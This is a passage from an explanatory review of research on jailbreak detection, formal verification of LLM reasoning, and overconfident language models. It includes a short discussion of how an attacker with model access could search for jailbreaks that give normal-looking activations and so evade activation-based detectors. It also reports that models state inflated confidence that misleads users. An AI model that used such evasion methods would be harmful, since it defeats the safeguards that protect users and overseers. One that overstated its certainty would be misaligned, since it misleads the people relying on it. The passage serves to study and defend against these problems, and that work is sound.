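A detector trained on known jailbreaks may miss new ones, and both jailbreak studies tested for this. The coverage study left three types of attack out of training. Its detector caught all the attacks from DeepInception, 94% to 99% of those from MASTERKEY (the jailbreak generator Wang helped develop), and 77% to 89% of those from GCG, which adds strings of odd characters to a request. AbnorDetector was tested on two collections absent from its training, MASTERKEY and WildJailbreak. The Full version caught between 91% and 100% of attacks, depending on the model and the collection. The Lite version usually caught more than 90% as well, but with the largest model it caught only 71% of WildJailbreak.

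These good results suggest that the classifiers learned something that different jailbreaks have in common. But nobody designed the attacks to evade this kind of detector, and an attacker who knows about it could look for a jailbreak that also produces normal-looking activations. Zhou and colleagues reply that this would be much harder because the attacker would have to meet both demands at once. That is plausible, but they did not test it. Doing so would show more about the detector's security than testing it on another collection of old jailbreaks.

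The coverage study gives some reason for doubt. In a small experiment on Llama-2, the researchers repeatedly rewrote jailbreaks and kept those that raised neuron coverage most. The fifth round produced 32 successful jailbreaks, compared with 12 when they chose at random. They were looking for unusual activations, but an attacker with a copy of the model could use the same measurements to look for jailbreaks that produce ordinary ones. Lite is probably easier to fool than Full, because very different patterns of activity can give the same number of active neurons.

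Zhou and colleagues propose handling threats that have no known examples by training a detector only on normal inputs and treating large deviations as suspicious, but they have not tested this. It might catch a new attack, but it would probably raise more false alarms because honest users also ask unusual questions.

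## The case for checking a model's reasoning formally

Formal methods can prove that a particular answer is right if someone has stated exactly what counts as right, whereas attacks and detectors can only expose failures. Wang first used formal methods under Jin Song Dong to analyze login protocols, and since 2024 he has joined Dong and others in arguing that AI agents need them too. Experiments by Wang's group support part of this argument. A theorem prover, a program that checks logical deductions, reliably identified faulty steps in a model's reasoning when the text was simple. When the language was more natural, it could not analyze about a third of the cases, mostly because an LLM had mistranslated the text into logic.

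### The position paper

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) made the argument in *Trustworthy AI Agents Require the Integration of Large Language Models and Formal Methods*, a position paper for ICML, a leading machine learning conference. Wang is fifth of the twelve authors and Dong is last, so the paper is better evidence of a view Wang shares than of a programme he leads. dblp lists a December 2024 version with the more modest term "roadmap" in its title.

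The argument runs as follows:

1. LLMs hallucinate because they learn to produce likely text, which may be neither true nor consistent. The authors cite a mathematical proof that no LLM can avoid this completely.
2. Fields such as medicine and law cannot tolerate these errors.
3. The usual remedies are insufficient. A model that looks up documents has better facts but does not reason better, and extra training does not easily produce deep reasoning.
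4. Formal methods can guarantee that a system has a stated property. For example, the operating-system kernel seL4 comes with proofs of its security.
5. But formal methods require experts, cope badly with large systems and cannot describe everything that happens in an unpredictable environment.
6. Each technique supplies what the other lacks, so trustworthy agents need both.

These premises make a good case for combining LLMs with formal methods, but they don't justify the word "require". A proof that errors are inevitable does not show how often they occur, and rare errors may be acceptable if a person reviews the output. The combined system still contains an LLM that can hallucinate. The authors reject four alternatives, including LLMs alone and formal methods alone, but do not compare their proposal with human review.

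In one of their examples, GPT-4o wrote a formal model of a car's locks that allowed a driver to put the key in a locked car. PAT, a tool that explores the states a system can reach, found a sequence of actions that locked the key inside. The LLM used this sequence to correct the model, and PAT confirmed that the problem was gone. However, PAT could find the flaw only because someone had defined a locked-in key as a failure.

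Verifying an LLM itself is much harder. Zhang and colleagues say this is because its answers can vary for the same input, it has too many possible inputs to check, and nobody can specify exactly how it should use language. They therefore recommend monitoring, in which a program checks an agent's behaviour against formal rules while it runs. This goal is more modest because monitoring covers only what the agent actually does. They admit that most existing monitors use vague rules, such as treating a stable answer as a sign that the model is not hallucinating.

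### Deriving questions from facts

One way to specify a correct answer is to derive it from known facts. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Drowzee*, automated this, with Wang as corresponding author. They collected about 1.6 million facts from Wikipedia and its sister database Wikidata, and combined them using five kinds of logical rule. These rules negate a statement, swap its two sides, reverse a relation, chain facts together, or combine the other rules. For example:

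served in(Karbyshev, World War I)
served in(Bernacchi, World War I)
→ served in the same war(Karbyshev, Bernacchi)

When the researchers asked whether Dmitry Karbyshev, a Russian general, and Louis Bernacchi, an Australian physicist, had taken part in the same war, Llama-2-7b-chat correctly answered yes. But it claimed that Karbyshev, who died in 1945, was born in 1960 and had been alive during World War II.

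To catch such cases, Drowzee asks for the model's reasons. It compares the names and relations in them with those in the correct explanation:

similarity = items in both explanations / items in either explanation

Drowzee reports a hallucination if the similarity of the names or of the relations is below 0.8. The formula is rather strict, since an explanation with all three necessary items and one harmless extra would score 0.75. An answer of "I don't know" counts as correct. Li and colleagues found no misclassified answers in a sample of 270, but they had used the same sample to choose the threshold.

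GPT-4 hallucinated in 24.7% of its answers to 7,200 questions, GPT-3.5 in 42.1%, and the worst of the six models in 59.8%. These models are now obsolete. The more lasting finding is that about half of the hallucinations came from faulty inference and about 40% from false knowledge, with some overlap. If that is right, checking a model's facts is not enough. Drowzee does not fully solve this problem, because it measures how closely an explanation resembles the correct one, not whether the conclusion follows.

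### Checking each step

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) used a theorem prover for that test in *Beyond Correctness*. Wang is again the corresponding author, and the software engineering conference ICSE accepted the paper for 2026.

Their tool, MATP, works on problems that give a set of premises and a conclusion to judge true or false. The LLM under test writes out its reasoning and then answers. MATP splits the reasoning into sentences and removes speculative ones. GPT-4o then translates the premises, the conclusion and the reasoning into first-order logic. In this notation, "If someone is smart and not kind then they are young" becomes:

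∀x ((smart(x) ∧ ¬kind(x)) → young(x))

This means that for every x, if x is smart and not kind, then x is young. The theorem prover Vampire compares each step S with the premises P. To prove S, it assumes that S is false and looks for a contradiction. MATP then labels the step:

- true if P proves S
- false if P proves the opposite of S
- unknown if P proves neither

MATP also checks whether the true steps are enough to prove the right answer, which catches correct answers reached by luck. In one problem, GPT-3.5 had to judge the statement "Fiona is not big", but it proved that Anne was big. Both statements were true, so its answer was still correct.

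Neither check matches human judgement exactly. MATP compares a step with the premises, not with the step before it, so a step that does not follow from the previous one can still pass. Reasoning that leaves an obvious premise unstated can fail the second check, although most readers would accept it.

Zheng and colleagues gave 1,083 problems to ten models, which produced 10,830 pieces of reasoning. Five of the models were general-purpose, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. The others were reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, which work through a problem at length before answering. The researchers also asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 to judge the steps directly, and compared all the judgements with human labels on a sample of 600. The scores below are macro F1 out of 100, a measure that penalises missed cases and false alarms and weights the three labels equally.

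| | ProntoQA-OOD | ProofWriter | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of text | Artificial, with invented words | Simple facts and rules | Written by people about the real world |
| Problems | 384 | 344 | 355 |
| MATP's score | 94 | 91 | 84 |
| GPT-4o's score | 48 | 49 | 45 |
| DeepSeek-R1's score | 61 | 42 | 38 |
| Reasoning MATP could not analyze | 1.0% | 1.2% | 31.9% |

MATP was clearly better than both judges. Newer LLMs would probably do better than these two, so its advantage may now be smaller.

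In the paper's tests, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was completely valid on more than 96% of the ProntoQA-OOD problems. General models such as Llama 3.1 8B answered about as accurately but often had no valid proof, though the paper gives no total for how many correct answers rested on faulty reasoning. Accuracy is an especially poor guide on this dataset because every conclusion in it is true, so a model that always answered "true" would get full marks.

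### Errors in translation

A theorem prover can give a valid proof of the wrong statement. McGinness and Baumgartner (2024), in *Automated Theorem Provers Help Improve Large Language Model Reasoning*, had already warned that this approach "critically hinges" on the LLM's translation, and MATP's failures support that warning. In the example about smart and unkind people, GPT-4o closed a bracket too early, so "for every x" no longer applied to "young". It also translated "either a plant or an animal" in a way that allowed both, even though the prompt explained the difference.

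On FOLIO, 96% of the translations ran without an error, but Vampire gave the correct result for the conclusion in only 71% of those, so MATP could use 68% of all the translations. Some of the mismatches were due to FOLIO itself, in which the researchers found several incorrectly annotated problems.

MATP detects many bad translations only because the dataset supplies the right answer. If Vampire's result differs from that answer, MATP discards the translation and tries again, up to three attempts. A doctor or lawyer with a new question would have no known answer to check against. This is the main obstacle to using MATP in practice, and Zheng and colleagues do not address it when they suggest that the tool could be adapted for high-stakes work.

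The position paper proposes three remedies for bad translations: criticism from other LLMs, automatically generated tests, and correction by the LLM itself using the solver's error messages. *Beyond Correctness* includes a simple trial of the third idea, in which GPT-4o saw its previous failed translation before trying again. This did not reduce failures, which rose from 116 to 118 out of 355 FOLIO problems on GPT-4o's reasoning and from 111 to 119 on DeepSeek-R1's. More specific feedback may work better, since the feedback in this trial did not identify the mistake, whereas PAT had shown exactly how the key got locked in the car.

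Wang and Dong have also worked directly on translation. AdaRule, another ICSE 2026 paper they co-wrote with others, converts ordinary language into temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events.

### Aims that are hard to specify

Even a perfect translation would show only that a conclusion follows from its premises. The premises could be false, and instructions for a crime can be logical. Wang and his colleagues could define privacy for a login protocol in one formula, but nobody has a comparable formula for "harmful content". Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that formal languages express less than ordinary language, and leave monitoring of ethical rules and hostile prompts to future research.

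Another problem, which Li and colleagues point out, is that a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer. A theorem prover can check the explanation, but not the computation that produced the answer.

Formal rules seem better suited to an agent's actions. "The agent may read these files but not delete them" is easy to state precisely, and a program can block any action that breaks the rule. Companies already sell products based on related methods. Byron Cook's team at Amazon Web Services laid the foundations for several of the company's products, including Bedrock Guardrails. In *Formal Methods as Agent Guardrails*, a 2026 interview with Software Engineering Daily, Cook discusses specifying agents' behaviour in temporal logic. Nieves, Brännström and Guerrero, writing independently of Wang's group, want to go further by formally verifying the dialogues of LLM agents, which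 is likely to be harder because language is difficult to specify precisely.

### Overconfident models and their users

People who use LLMs rarely have a theorem prover, so they have to judge for themselves how much to trust an answer. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) studied how well models and people make this judgment. Wang and Lorenz Goette, an economist at NUS, are the paper's corresponding authors.

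The team used Drowzee's method to generate 10,000 yes-or-no questions. Five LLMs answered them and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. In an online experiment, people answered questions from a subset of 2,000, and the researchers analyzed 545 participants. The results on this subset were:

| | Correct answers | Average confidence | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 35% | 95% | 60 |
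| GPT-4o | 68% | 94% | 26 |
| o1 | 81% | 96% | 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 85% | 24 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 62% | 95% | 33 |
| People | 66% | 70% | 4 |

The difference is large, though the comparison somewhat favours people, who could earn a bonus for reporting their confidence accurately. When people were completely sure, they were right 81% of the time, about the same as GPT-4o. But GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about 26 points for every 10-point drop in confidence, so at 90% confidence it was right only about 54% of the time, no better than people who thought they were guessing.

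Sun and colleagues see this as a strong form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people who know little about a subject to overrate their knowledge. A simpler explanation is that the models use only the top of the confidence scale. Their scores help distinguish better answers from worse ones but are too high, and a developer could probably correct much of this by rescaling them.

In a second experiment, participants answered ten questions and could then revise their answers. Some first saw an answer from GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1, with or without the model's stated confidence. The analysis covered 1,161 people:

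| What participants saw | Correct, before and after | Confidence, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 64.8%, 65.2% | 68.1%, 69.2% |
| The LLM's answer | 63.0%, 69.0% | 66.7%, 77.7% |
| The answer and the LLM's confidence | 62.4%, 69.9% | 68.5%, 84.5% |

The LLMs increased people's accuracy, but increased their confidence more. Compared with the group that saw nothing new, overconfidence rose by 4.2 points among people who saw only the model's answer and by 7.6 points among those who also saw its confidence. Showing the model's confidence did not significantly improve people's accuracy. A chatbot that states how sure it is can mislead users unless the developer has corrected its confidence estimates.

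The models' less confident answers, at 80% to 90% confidence, did the most harm, raising overconfidence by 13 to 16 points without making people more accurate. Sun and colleagues argue that users could end up worse off overall if they invest too much based on such advice. This is plausible, but it comes from a theoretical model, and the experiment did not include investment decisions.

*People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (University of Washington, 2025) reports similar evidence from recruitment. In an experiment, researchers gave participants deliberately racially biased AI recommendations about equally qualified applicants, and the participants tended to follow them.

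### The debiaSING grant

Goette and Wang are continuing this research with a grant from Singapore's Social Science Research Council. The funder's notice, *debiasSING* (2025), lists Goette as principal investigator and NUS as the host, but does not mention Wang. In May 2026, Wang announced the award as "our" grant, running from 2026 to 2030, and invited applications for research jobs at NUS, so he appears to be on the team, but his formal role is unclear.

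The project was one of four successful proposals out of 30, according to the Social Science Research Council's *SSHR-Thematic Grant Results*. It received a type B grant. In an earlier round, such grants were worth more than S$1 million and up to S$5 million over three to five years, according to the Singapore Ministry of Education's *Annex A Next Tranche of SSHR Funding*.

The team plans to define, measure and reduce biases in people and AI. It will measure them using large numbers of automatically generated test cases, as in the overconfidence study. To reduce bias in LLMs, it will look for the internal activations most responsible for it and change those parts of the network, an approach related to Wang's work on hidden states. The researchers will then test whether people make better decisions with the corrected models.
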